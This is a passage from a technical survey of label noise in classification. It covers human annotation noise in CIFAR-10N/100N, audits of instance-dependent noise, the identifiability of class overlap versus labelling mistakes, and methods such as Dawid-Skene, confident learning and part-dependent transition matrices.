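| CIFAR-100N fine | One worker's choice among 100 classes | 40.20% |

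Building the "Worst" labels requires the clean labels, so they do not represent what any annotator would produce. Some of the variation in CIFAR-10N's noise rate comes from the workers and not the images. Wei and colleagues divided the images at random into ten batches, yet the noise rate of the first answers ranged from 13.44% to 23.74% across batches. They suspect that more careless workers took part in the noisiest batch.

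Wei and colleagues trained a network on the clean CIFAR-10 labels and used its internal representation to measure similarity between images. They split each clean class into five clusters of similar images and counted how often each recorded label occurred in each cluster. The label frequencies in a cluster estimate one row of T(x). Under class-conditional noise, the five rows for a class should differ only by chance. As a control, they generated artificial labels with the same average T as the human labels but no dependence on the features.

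The artificial rows were nearly identical within each class, while the human ones clearly differed. Wei and colleagues measured the squared distance between each human row and its artificial counterpart, and compared it with the distance between two artificial versions. They repeated this ten times with altered copies of the images and applied a t-test, which gave p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶ for CIFAR-10N and 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for CIFAR-100N. These p-values are probably too small, because the t-test treats the ten repetitions as independent even though they reuse the same human labels. The p-values also do not measure how much the flip rates vary, which matters more for learning.

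In tests of individual classes, the difference was significant for every CIFAR-10N class except "automobile", but it was not significant for about 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100N classes. Wei and colleagues conclude that human noise may be class-conditional for some classes. This is possible, but the tests could easily have missed moderate differences, because each CIFAR-100N class has only 500 images, or about 100 per cluster. At a 40% flip rate, the standard error for one cluster is about 5 percentage points.

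Some of the flips in CIFAR-100N are clearly related to what the image shows. Several photographs in the "flatfish" class show a man holding the fish, and workers often labelled them "man", which they would have no reason to do for a photograph of the fish alone. "Man" is also a correct label for these photographs, so the 40.20% noise rate includes some answers that count as wrong only because the dataset allows one label per image.

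### Comparing simulated labels with human ones

If human errors depend on the features, simulated errors that also depend on the features should resemble human errors more than random flips do. Gu, Masotto and colleagues tested this in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021), using the votes in CIFAR-10H. They trained imperfect classifiers on part of the clean training data and had ten of them label each test image. For comparison, they generated uniform flips at the classifiers' error rate and class-conditional flips with the same table T as the classifiers' errors.

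Each image then has two distributions over the ten classes, one from the people and one from the simulation. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probability, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no class in common. Gu and colleagues averaged this distance over all images. Because only about 4.8% of the human labels were wrong, they first increased that share to match each simulation.

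| Error rate | Uniform flips | Class-conditional flips | Classifiers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.180 |
| 21.7% | 0.335 | 0.320 | 0.301 |
| 52.4% | 0.787 | 0.766 | 0.742 |

The classifiers' labels are closest to the human ones at every error rate, but not by much. At the highest rate, the uncertainty intervals (±0.019 for each figure) overlap. At the lowest rate, the distance would be 0.26 if the people and the simulation had made their mistakes on entirely different images. The classifiers' distance is 0.180, which is nearer to that value than to a perfect match. The experiment supports feature dependence in human labels, but it also shows that classifiers make many mistakes that people don't.

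Islam and colleagues, who had classifiers label degraded photographs, report distances of 0.133 to 0.146 at error rates of 10% to 12%, and conclude that their labels are closer to human ones than Gu and colleagues' are. The comparison may be unfair because Gu and colleagues' published distances use the human labels with added errors. Islam and colleagues' own distances are so close to their noise rates that they appear to use the original human votes, which are mostly correct. They also propose measuring feature dependence by the average squared distance between each example's row of T(x) and the average row for its class, which is zero under class-conditional noise. This measure is similar to Wei and colleagues' comparison, but uses individual images instead of clusters.

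### An audit for one class

Most datasets have no clean labels, but a practitioner can relabel a sample. The following audit checks whether cats, say, are mislabelled more often near a model's decision boundary than far from it:

1. Score every item with a model that did not train on that item's label. Call an item "near" if the model's two highest class probabilities are close together, and "far" if they are wide apart.
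2. Draw items at random from each group, regardless of their recorded labels. To avoid relabelling thousands of trucks, draw only items for which the model ranks "cat" first or second.
3. Ask someone to relabel them in shuffled order, without seeing the recorded label, the model's output or the group. Allow "unclear" as an answer.
4. Keep the items whose new label is "cat", continue until there are 300 in each group, and count those whose recorded label is something else.

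Auditing only the items recorded as cats would not measure how often actual cats are mislabeled, because it would miss cats recorded as dogs. The share of wrong labels among recorded cats can vary with the features even under class-conditional noise.

Suppose the audit finds 75 errors among the near cats and 15 among the far ones, or 25% and 5%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75/300 + 0.05 × 0.95/300) ≈ 0.028,

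so the difference of 20 points is about seven standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. If the rates were 10% and 5%, the difference would be about 2.3 standard errors, which is close to the smallest difference that this sample size can detect reliably.

The overall flip rate for cats is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size. If 10% of cats are near the boundary, with a flip rate of 25%, and 90% are far from it, with a flip rate of 5%, the overall rate is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 5% = 7%. *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings* (2026) reports an audit in which one annotator labelled 5,000 audio clips from six groups without seeing the model's output. The researchers similarly weighted each group by its total duration.

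Relabellers also make mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes how to correct for these using control images whose true labels are known. The annotator never called a correct control label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If the relabeller in the cat audit accepted wrong labels at the same rate, the true error rates would be 25%/0.71, or 35%, near the boundary and 7% far from it. But relabellers probably make more mistakes near the boundary, so each group needs its own controls. If several careful people cannot agree on an item, it may have no single correct label, and counting it as an error would confuse class overlap with mistakes.

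### How the model can bias the audit

The result is unreliable if the model has trained on the labels that the audit is checking. Suppose the noise is uniform and a cat is labeled "dog". Partway through training, similar images raise the model's probability of "cat" and the wrong label raises its probability of "dog". The two probabilities end up close, so the item goes into the near group. The audit would find more errors near the boundary even though every cat had the same chance of a wrong label.

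With longer training the bias can reverse, because the network memorises the wrong label and confidently predicts "dog". This moves the item into the far group and can hide a real concentration of errors near the boundary. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), the share of labels that a model disagreed with was close to the true noise rate after two epochs (passes through the training data). After 40 epochs, memorisation had reduced this share to between 0.0% and 1.9%, although 8% to 58% of the labels were wrong.

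The usual remedy is to split the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) found that this helped to detect wrong labels on three datasets where models had memorised the wrong labels, but gave no clear benefit elsewhere. In the audit, the split keeps the comparison valid. Under class-conditional noise, among items of the same clean class, a score from a model that never saw an item's label is unrelated to whether that label is wrong. A difference between the groups is then evidence against class-conditional noise, even if the model is poor. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* also warns that models trained on different parts may differ in confidence, so it is safer to choose the near and far items separately within each part.

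Splitting the data does not remove errors that follow a pattern. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) points out that networks can learn systematic human mistakes without memorising individual labels. A model trained on web images may confidently classify construction cranes as birds, even in photographs it has never seen. The mislabelled cranes would then be in the far group. The audit would still show that reliability varies, but the errors would be far from the model's boundary and not necessarily from the true one. A model trained on other data, such as a general image model, avoids learning this dataset's mistakes, although it may have different ones.

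Grouping items by whether the model disagrees with the recorded label does not work either, because the groups then depend on the label itself. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes an expert review of ImageNet that compared images flagged by a label-error detection algorithm with a random sample of the rest. The flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled, but a useful detector would produce such a gap under any kind of noise. About 16% of the unflagged images, which made up 89% of the total, were also mislabelled. Including them raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%, so most of the errors were among the unflagged images.

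## Telling class overlap from labelling mistakes

Doubt about a label may come from class overlap or from labelling mistakes. Relabelling fixes mistakes, but overlap shrinks only with better features, such as the result of another blood test. Oyen and colleagues note that the recorded labels alone do not generally show which of the two is present.

### Many explanations for one number

Suppose that 70% of patients with certain biomarkers have a cancer diagnosis on record, so η̃(x) = 0.7. Each row of this table would produce that figure:

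| Share who have cancer, η(x) | Share of labels that flip | Share with a recorded diagnosis, η̃(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0.7 |

Cancer is the more likely class in every row, so the best prediction is the same, but a patient's chance of being healthy ranges from 0 to 30%. Any equal flip rate f from 0 to 0.3 fits the recorded cancer share of 0.7 if η(x) = (0.7 − f)/(1 − 2f), and unequal rates add more possibilities. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with a clean posterior of 0.7 in which 10% of class 1 and 23.3% of class 0 flip. The errors cancel, so η̃(x) stays at 0.7 even though 14% of the labels are wrong. With three classes, *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that recorded shares of 25%, 45%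 and 30% fit a clean posterior of about (0.18, 0.59, 0.23) with one transition matrix and (0.13, 0.70, 0.17) with another. Data from more patients with the same biomarkers would make the recorded shares more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

Assuming that T is the same everywhere does not remove the ambiguity. In the four-group example, the labels recorded under uniform flips at 0.2 also fit a population with clean probabilities of 0.212, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.788 and no labelling mistakes. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* concludes more generally that, under class-conditional noise, the labels determine neither the noise rates nor the distribution of features in each class without further assumptions.

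### Why asking more people may not help

Suppose that two annotators see only a patient's biomarkers. If all patients with those biomarkers have cancer and each annotator independently errs 30% of the time, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so they agree 58% of the time. Now suppose that only 70% of these patients have cancer. The annotators cannot tell which ones, but if each independently diagnoses cancer 70% of the time, they again agree 58% of the time. A hundred annotators would split about 70 to 30 in either situation. Repeated labelling cannot distinguish the two because it measures only the spread of recorded opinion, which is η̃(x) again.

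The agreement rate changes if annotators know something about the patient that x leaves out. If 70% of the patients have cancer and both annotators copy the result of a conclusive biopsy, they always agree. If 90% have cancer and each annotator examines the patient and independently errs 25% of the time, they agree in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. Agreement above 58% therefore shows that the annotators are responding to a difference between patients with the same biomarkers, although that difference could be a misleading cue.

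Annotators of photographs usually see the same pixels as the classifier, so even CIFAR-10H's many votes per image cannot separate class overlap from labelling mistakes without a further assumption.

### Assumptions about the classes

The strongest assumption is that the classes are separable, so that η(x) is 0 or 1 everywhere. If, in addition, fewer than half of the labels at each x are wrong, the majority label is the clean one and the minority share is the flip rate. Separability is reasonable for sharp photographs of cats and trucks. Where classes overlap, the assumption treats all the overlap as mistakes. It gives a noise rate of 21% for the four groups even when every label is correct. The method also fails where most labels are wrong. When 80% of group D's labels flip, the majority label puts D in class 0 with a flip rate of 21%.

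Anchor points allow some overlap. An anchor point for class i is an example that certainly belongs to that class, so η_i(x) = 1. The noisy posterior there equals row i of T, because no other class contributes to it. Suppose that 15% of patients who certainly do not have cancer have a recorded diagnosis of it, compared with 75% of patients who certainly do. The estimate of T is then

| Clean label | Recorded 0 | Recorded 1 |
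|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If T is the same everywhere, one can now calculate the clean posterior for any other patient from η̃(x). Where η̃(x) = 0.6, the clean posterior is (0.6 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.25 − 0.15) = 0.75. Because of class overlap, even the Bayes classifier misclassifies 25% of these patients, and labelling mistakes make 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 22.5% of their labels wrong.

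Anchor points are usually unknown, so the standard method picks, for each class, the example with the highest estimated noisy probability of that class (described in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021). In the two-class case with constant T, η̃(x) lies between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₁ and reaches these limits only at anchor points. The method depends heavily on a few estimates, and de Juan and colleagues warn that a poor estimate at a single point can produce a large error in T. Small errors in T can also matter. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives a five-class example in which changing two entries of T, by about 2% of the matrix in total, makes the third class look most probable instead of the fourth.

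If the classes overlap everywhere, there are no anchor points. Suppose that η(x) ranges only from 0.1 to 0.9 and that every label is correct. The method treats the points at these extremes as anchor points and estimates that 10% of the labels in each class are flipped. It then adjusts a posterior of 0.7 to 0.75, wrongly attributing some of the overlap to labelling mistakes.

Scott, Blanchard and Handy proposed a weaker condition called mutual irreducibility, and *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) develops it in full. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the features within each clean class. They are mutually irreducible if neither is a mixture that includes the other. For continuous features, this means that the ratio of their densities, p₁(x)/p₀(x), comes arbitrarily close to zero in some places and grows without limit in others. The clean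 posterior then approaches 0 and 1 but need not reach either. If the share of wrong labels among recorded 0s and the share among recorded 1s also add up to less than one, the recorded labels determine both noise rates and both distributions.

For any two different distributions of recorded classes, exactly one solution meets these conditions, and it has the most label noise that constant rates allow. The method therefore overstates mistakes when the condition is false. Two normal distributions with equal variances and different means satisfy the condition, but two with unequal variances do not. For example, if class 0 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class 1 has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the density of class 1 never falls below about 0.26 times that of class 0. Even with perfect labels, the method would then estimate that 26% of the recorded 1s are really 0s. Moving the mean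 of class 1 to 6 reduces this error to about 0.1%.

Blanchard and colleagues also argue that mutual irreducibility is necessary in a certain sense. Any method must return the mutually irreducible solution if it works for every pair of recorded distributions, treats the classes alike, gives noise rates that change continuously, and still recovers its own solutions after slight contamination. A method that returns a different solution must give up one of these properties, for example by assuming that both classes are normally distributed.

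With three or more classes, Li and colleagues' method doesn't need anchor points if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered". The noisy posteriors, plotted as points, all lie inside a shape whose corners are the rows of T, and under this condition the true T gives the smallest such shape. For three classes, the condition holds if, for every ordered pair of classes, some photographs are 70% likely to show the first, 30% likely to show the second and certain not to show the third. With two classes, the condition requires anchor points.

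### Several labels that are independent given the clean label

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model uses several annotators per item. Each annotator has a constant transition matrix, and their errors are independent once the clean label is fixed. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, set out when this determines the error rates in the two-class case. Counting the frequencies that one can observe and the quantities that one has to estimate shows why three annotators are enough:

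| Labels per item | Independent frequencies | Unknown quantities |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 5 |
| Two, with items in two groups that have different class shares | 6 | 6 |
| Three | 7 | 7 |

With three annotators, class overlap can be separated from labelling mistakes by looking at how their labels vary together. Let μ be the share of class 1 and let δ_j = 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀, where ρ₁ and ρ₀ are annotator j's error rates on the two classes. The annotators are independent given the clean label, so any covariance between the labels of annotators 1 and 2 comes from the clean label and equals δ₁δ₂μ(1 − μ). The joint central moment of all three annotators' labels is δ₁δ₂δ₃μ(1 − μ)(1 − 2μ). Squaring this moment and dividing by the product of the three covariances gives (1 − 2μ)²/(μ(1 − μ)), which determines μ up to swapping the two classes. Assuming that an annotator is better than chance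 determines which class is which. The covariances then give each δ_j, and the annotators' average labels give the separate error rates.

Differences in difficulty between items violate the Dawid–Skene model's assumption that annotators err independently given the true class. Suppose that two classes are equally common, and that three annotators are always right on 80% of the items and guess at random on the other 20%. Each is wrong on 10% of the items, and any two disagree on 10%. Under the model, two annotators with error rate e disagree on 2e(1 − e) of the items, which gives e = 5.3%. This is about half the true rate because the annotators often make the same mistake on difficult items, which makes them look more accurate under the model. The underestimate can't be detected from the labels alone, because the model reproduces the frequency of every combination of three labels exactly.

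### Outside evidence

Biopsies can separate overlap from mistakes without assumptions about anchor points or independence. If doctors biopsy 100 randomly chosen patients for whom η̃(x) = 0.7, they should find about 100, 90 or 70 cancers under the three explanations in the table above. The standard error is at most about 5 percentage points, so this sample would usually distinguish the explanations. Comparing the biopsies with the recorded diagnoses also gives the flip rates at this x directly.

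The patients must be a random sample. If doctors biopsy only those who look ill, the results will overstate η(x). Pathologists also have to interpret the tissue, and Hanada and Futami cite research on breast biopsies among their evidence that medical experts disagree. Where a full check is too expensive, even a few reliable labels can help. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that they reduce the error in estimates of the Dawid–Skene matrices.

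### When the transition matrix changes with x

Anchor points reveal T only at those points. Under the labelling process that flips 38% of labels in groups B and C but only 2% in A and D, the highest and lowest noisy posteriors are 0.961 in D and 0.039 in A, so the standard method estimates a flip rate of 3.9% everywhere. It then estimates the clean posterior in B at 0.474 instead of 0.40 and counts most of the labelling mistakes there as class overlap.

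The process that flips 80% of group D's labels does more damage. Group C now has the highest noisy posterior, 0.60, so the method uses it as an anchor point and estimates that 40% of class 1 labels flip. The corrected posterior in group B becomes (0.40 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02) = 0.66, which makes a correct decision wrong. Accuracy falls from 0.55 without correction to 0.50 with it. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) likewise finds that methods that estimate a single T perform much worse under feature-dependent noise than under uniform noise.

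*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) extends the three-annotator argument to error rates that depend on recorded covariates. It requires at least three labels that are independent given the true class and the covariates. This amounts to applying Dawid and Skene's reasoning at each value of the covariates. The method can work when the covariates are a rough summary, such as a document's length and source, because annotators who read the whole document can still respond to its true class. It fails if the annotators are language models that make the same mistakes for reasons the covariates don't capture.

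In *MIND*, Ren (2026) assumes that T(x) is a weighted mixture of a few fixed matrices, each of which applies alone in some region of feature space, and states that the matrices and weights are then unique. In the proof sketch, Ren argues that each matrix can be recovered from the noisy labels in its region because its diagonal entries are the largest. But the identity matrix also has this property, so the labels there are still consistent with no mistakes and η(x) = η̃(x). The argument seems to need a further assumption about the clean posterior, such as anchor points within each region. In practice, Ren's method uses the classifier's predictions in place of clean labels.

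*Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers* (Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu, 2024) studies data in which most items share one T and a minority, the outliers, do not. With one annotator, the labels cannot identify the clean posterior, because a flexible classifier can reproduce η̃(x) exactly while assuming no mistakes and no outliers. With several annotators, their noisy posteriors for an item can be joined into a single list. For three annotators and ten classes, the list has 30 numbers, but the lists for ordinary items all lie in a ten-dimensional subspace because each list is the item's clean posterior multiplied by the same three matrices. An outlier's list will probably fall outside that subspace. Identifying the clean classifier also requires other conditions, such as sufficiently scattered posteriors. The method compares items with one another, so it can work even if the annotators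 see nothing beyond x, but not if most items have their own T(x).

Two earlier results concern repeated labels for a single x. In 2022, Liu and colleagues proved that three independent labels are necessary and sufficient for any number of classes if T(x) has full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. Their proof uses a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about recovering a hidden variable from several observations of it. In 2023, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro proved that, with C classes and no condition on T(x), 2C − 1 labels per example are necessary and sufficient. This means 19 labels for ten classes and 1,999 for the thousand classes of WebVision, a large set of web images.

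Neither result separates class overlap from labelling mistakes when annotators see only x, because all rows of T(x) are then the same and the matrix has rank one. More than 19 votes identify a mixture of opinions, but here the mixture has only one component, η̃(x).

Liu and colleagues also discuss borrowing labels from an example's two nearest neighbours, which assumes that all three share a clean label and a transition matrix. They cite an earlier test on images in which over 99% of examples shared a label with their neighbours when the features came from a network trained on clean labels, and around 80% when the network was trained on noisy ones. The shared-label assumption is less reliable where classes overlap. Three patients with a clean posterior of 0.7 have the same clean label only 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of the time, and the method would treat the differences between their labels as labelling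 mistakes.

### Whether a true label exists

No test can show whether a comment is offensive in the way that a biopsy can show whether a patient has cancer. If 70 out of 100 people call a comment offensive, their votes are consistent with two accounts. In the first, the comment is offensive and 30 people were wrong, so η(x) = 1 with a 30% flip rate. In the second, people differ about what is offensive, so η(x) = 0.7 and there is no error to correct.

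Barbara Plank defends the second view in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). She argues that researchers should stop treating all disagreement as noise to remove and should account for it when they collect data, train models and evaluate them. Votes that Nie and colleagues collected on language inference give her view some support, since a second group of 100 people divided in nearly the same way as the first. But the same would happen if each item had a true label and its own error rate, so repeatability does not show which view is right.

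One objection to defining the truth as the distribution of votes is that no vote can then be wrong, though some are plainly mistakes, such as mis-clicks and misreadings. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates errors from real disagreement without choosing a single true label. Annotators explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations make sense. A label counts as an error if the people who gave it no longer accept their own reasons for it.

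Another reply is that a distribution of opinion depends on whose opinions it includes. If 70% of one group and 40% of another find a comment offensive, η(x) is undefined until someone chooses a population. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger and colleagues treat this as a choice that depends on the project's purpose. A project can ask annotators for their own views, so that disagreement is part of the result, or ask them to apply a fixed rule, so that a label can be wrong. Unclear rules can also cause disagreement that looks like a difference of opinion, as in the study where annotators agreed more after Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions.

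The choice can reverse the evaluation of a model. Hanada and Futami used an image model to score CIFAR-10N photographs as animals or vehicles, then adjusted its probabilities to match the average of three human labels. The average gap between the probabilities and the human votes fell from 2.8 to 0.45 percentage points, but the gap to the original CIFAR-10 labels grew. Correcting for the annotators' estimated error rates instead brought the model closer to the original labels but raised the gap to the votes to 4.3 points. The original labels are the sensible target for animals and vehicles, but for offensive comments the votes may be what the model should predict, and the same correction would then make its probabilities worse.

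## Estimating how reliable each label is

Even at a single x, a label's reliability can mean either the flip rate or the chance that the recorded label is right. In one of the earlier examples, 90% of the patients have cancer and 25% of the labels flip, whether or not the patient has cancer, so 70% have a recorded diagnosis. A recorded diagnosis is right in 0.9 × 0.75/0.7 = 96% of these cases, but a recorded "no cancer" is right in only 0.1 × 0.75/0.3 = 25%. Methods for estimating reliability differ in which of these numbers they produce and in how much information they need. The table lists the methods that need the most information first. The last six use only one recorded label per example and rely on assumptions, because the recorded labels alone cannot separate overlap from mistakes.

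| Method | Extra information | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | Several labels per example | The noisy posterior η̃(x) |
| Confidence scores | A score for each label | T(x) for each training example |
| Confident learning | None | A single T and a list of suspect labels |
| Part-dependent matrices | None | T(x) |
| Instance-confidence embedding | None | One number per training example |
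| Noise on final-layer scores | None | The spread of the class scores at any x |
| Reliability network | None | How predictable the label is at any x |
| Trust scores | None | Trust in the recorded label and in the model's replacement |

### Repeated labels

If several people label the same item, the share who choose a class estimates the item's noisy posterior for that class. For a true share p and n independent labels, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.7 this is 0.145 with 10 labels and 0.065 with 50. Ten labels may not even identify the more popular class, since at p = 0.7 they give the wrong majority about 5% of the time and a tie another 10%.

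The formula fails when the votes are unanimous, because it gives a standard error of zero. An item with a true share of 0.95 gets ten identical votes 60% of the time. Adding one imaginary vote for each class gives an estimate of 11/12, or 0.92, instead of 1.

The votes also have to be independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of votes on an item reduces 50 votes to the equivalent of 50/(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 8.5 independent ones. If everyone makes the same mistake, more votes make the wrong answer look more certain.

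### Confidence scores

Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, study data in which each label comes with a score r, the probability that the label is correct. The score could come from an annotator or from the output probabilities of an automatic labeller. For an example with recorded class i, Bayes' rule turns the score into one entry of the transition matrix:

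T_ii(x) = r · η̃_i(x)/η_i(x).

Suppose a photograph recorded as "dog" has a score of 0.6. A classifier trained on the recorded labels gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, which estimates η̃. A second classifier, which is learning to predict the clean label, currently gives it 0.4, which estimates η. The dog-to-dog entry is 0.6 × 0.5/0.4 = 0.75, so a dog in a photograph like this is labelled correctly three times out of four. The other 0.25 is split among the wrong classes in fixed proportions, which Berthon and colleagues estimate from anchor points. If 80% of mislabelled dogs are recorded as cats, the dog-to-cat entry is 0.2.

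The score gives no direct information about the rows for other classes, so the method fills their diagonals with class averages. It then trains the second classifier for another epoch using these matrices, updates the estimate of η and repeats.

The fixed proportions are the weakest assumption. Berthon and colleagues defend them with the example of two bird species that differ only in the shape of their tails. A hidden tail makes a mistake more likely, but the mistake is still to confuse one species with the other. The flatfish photographs that workers labelled "man" in CIFAR-100N are a counterexample, because the choice of wrong label depended on the photograph.

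Inaccurate scores are another risk. On artificial data, Berthon and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.6 to the scores, and the method still performed well. This did not test the effect of annotators who are consistently too confident. In the tests on standard image datasets, one classifier produced both the labels and the scores, which probably made the scores unusually informative. Clothing1M has no scores, so Berthon and colleagues trained a classifier on its hand-corrected labels and used the probability it gave to each seller's label. Their accuracy of 73.35%, compared with 70.11% for Co-Teaching, therefore depends on tens of thousands of clean labels and not on annotators' confidence.

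### Confident learning

Confident learning needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples recorded as belonging to it. This average is the class's threshold.
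3. For each example, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out.
4. Count the remaining examples in a matrix with the recorded class in the rows and the class from step 3 in the columns.
5. Scale each row to match the number of examples recorded in that class, and convert the counts to shares of the whole dataset.

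Off-diagonal entries represent suspected label errors. Dividing each column of the scaled matrix by its sum gives an estimate of T, but with the clean classes in the columns instead of the rows.

The thresholds correct for models that are more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for dogs and 0.7 for cats. If the model gives a photograph labelled "dog" a cat probability of 0.72, the photograph counts as a mislabelled cat. If it gives a photograph labelled "cat" a dog probability of 0.85, the photograph does not count as a mislabelled dog, even though "dog" is the most probable class, because 0.85 is below the dog threshold and may come from the model's general bias towards that class.

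Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error exactly under certain conditions, including class-conditional noise. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that the predicted probabilities depend only on an example's clean class, so the model gives every cat the same probabilities. A later version allows errors in individual predictions, as long as they do not move a probability to the wrong side of its threshold.

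The four-group example illustrates what happens when these conditions fail. Suppose that the model has learned the recorded probabilities in each group perfectly. Applying the thresholds to each labelling process gives these results:

| Labelling process | Labels flagged | Flagged labels that are wrong | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0% | 0% | none exist |
| Every label flips at 0.2 | 10.6% | 92% | 49% |
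| Class 1 flips at 0.4, class 0 never | 10.6% | 92% | 49% |
| Flips at 0.38 in B and C, at 0.02 in A and D | 2.0% | 50% | 5% |
| Flips at 0.8 in D, none elsewhere | 15.8% | 2.5% | 2% |

The method does well on the two class-conditional processes. When the errors are concentrated in the ambiguous groups, it leaves out B and C, so it misses nearly all the errors. When the errors are in D, most recorded labels there are 0, so the method flags the 1s that were not flipped. It also flags every recorded 0 in group C, all of which are correct, because the shortage of confident class 1 examples lowers that class's threshold to 0.46.

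Northcutt and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with artificial class-conditional noise, which suits the method. With 20% of the labels wrong, 67% of the labels it flagged were errors, and it found 86% of all errors. On ImageNet, where the noise is natural, they checked 500 flagged images by hand. In 58% of them, the label was wrong, the image showed several objects, or the classes overlapped.

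### Transition matrices built from parts

Another approach estimates T(x) itself but restricts how it can vary. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, assume that annotators recognise objects by their parts and that each part has its own transition matrix. The method trains a network on the recorded labels and takes its internal description of each image. It then finds a small number of "parts" whose weighted mixtures approximately reproduce these descriptions. Each image has non-negative weights h_j(x) that add up to one, and its transition matrix is the same mixture of the parts' matrices P^j:

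T(x) ≈ Σ_j h_j(x) P^j.

For example, if cats are labeled as dogs 40% of the time under one part's matrix and 10% under another's, an image with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on those parts has a cat-to-dog rate of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 31%.

The method estimates the parts' matrices from anchor points. Each anchor point for cats gives the cat row of T(x), and so an equation for the cat rows of the parts' matrices. With ten parts, the method needs at least ten anchor points per class. If no anchor points are known, it picks likely ones with the standard method.

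Ambiguous images provide no anchor points, so the estimate for a blurred cat depends entirely on the assumption that the weights used to reconstruct its features also describe how people mislabel it. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be strong, and add a correction term to T(x), learned during training.

On CIFAR-10 with 50% artificial noise, their matrices were much closer to the true ones than a single T was, and the number of parts made little difference. But their noise generator draws each image's flip rate at random around the overall rate, and uses the image's features only to choose which wrong label replaces the clean one. The test therefore measures how well the method predicts which wrong label an image gets, but not whether it can find the images whose labels are least reliable.

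### One number per training example

For an unambiguous image, only one row of T(x) affects the noisy posterior, so estimating the whole matrix may be unnecessary. Zhang and Sugiyama (2021), in *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding*, replace it with a single number C between 0 and 1 for each training example. If the classifier predicts probabilities p over K classes, the training loss uses

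q = C · p + (1 − C)/K

instead. At C = 1 the prediction is unchanged, and at C = 0 it becomes an even spread over all classes. Training adjusts C along with the classifier. Suppose that an image in a ten-class dataset has the recorded label "dog", to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.02. The loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.9 at C = 1 but only −ln 0.1 = 2.3 at C = 0, so training lowers C. The classifier then has less reason to change its prediction to fit a label that is probably wrong.

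C is more useful for ranking examples than for measuring their reliability, because it is not the probability that the label is correct. For a fixed prediction, this loss always pushes C towards 1 if the recorded label's probability is above 1/K and towards 0 if it is below, so a label with a probability of 0.15 in a ten-class dataset would eventually get full confidence. Intermediate values partly reflect how training went.

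Zhang and Sugiyama flipped half the labels at random in six image datasets, and C tended to be lower for the flipped labels. They then trained on the original labels and looked at the examples with the lowest values. Some were real errors, such as "He I often sees Mary", which was marked as acceptable in a dataset of sentences labelled for grammaticality. Others were correctly labelled but unusual, such as the kiwis, owls and chickens in CIFAR-10, which do not look like typical birds. The method cannot score new examples, because each C belongs to one training example. Zhang and Sugiyama chose this design because the labels of two similar images can differ in reliability for reasons unrelated to their appearance.

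### Noise on a network's final scores

Other methods give the network a second output that estimates uncertainty for any input. An ordinary classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and choosing the class with the highest total gives the same probabilities. This noise has the same spread for every class and image.

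Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*, use normally distributed noise whose spread depends on the image and the class. This has no simple formula for the class probabilities, so they estimate them by sampling:

1. The network outputs a mean score and a spread for each class.
2. The method draws a set of random scores from these distributions, and repeats this many times.
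3. It applies the softmax function to each set, after dividing the scores by a temperature τ.
4. It averages the results to get the class probabilities, and trains the network on them as usual.

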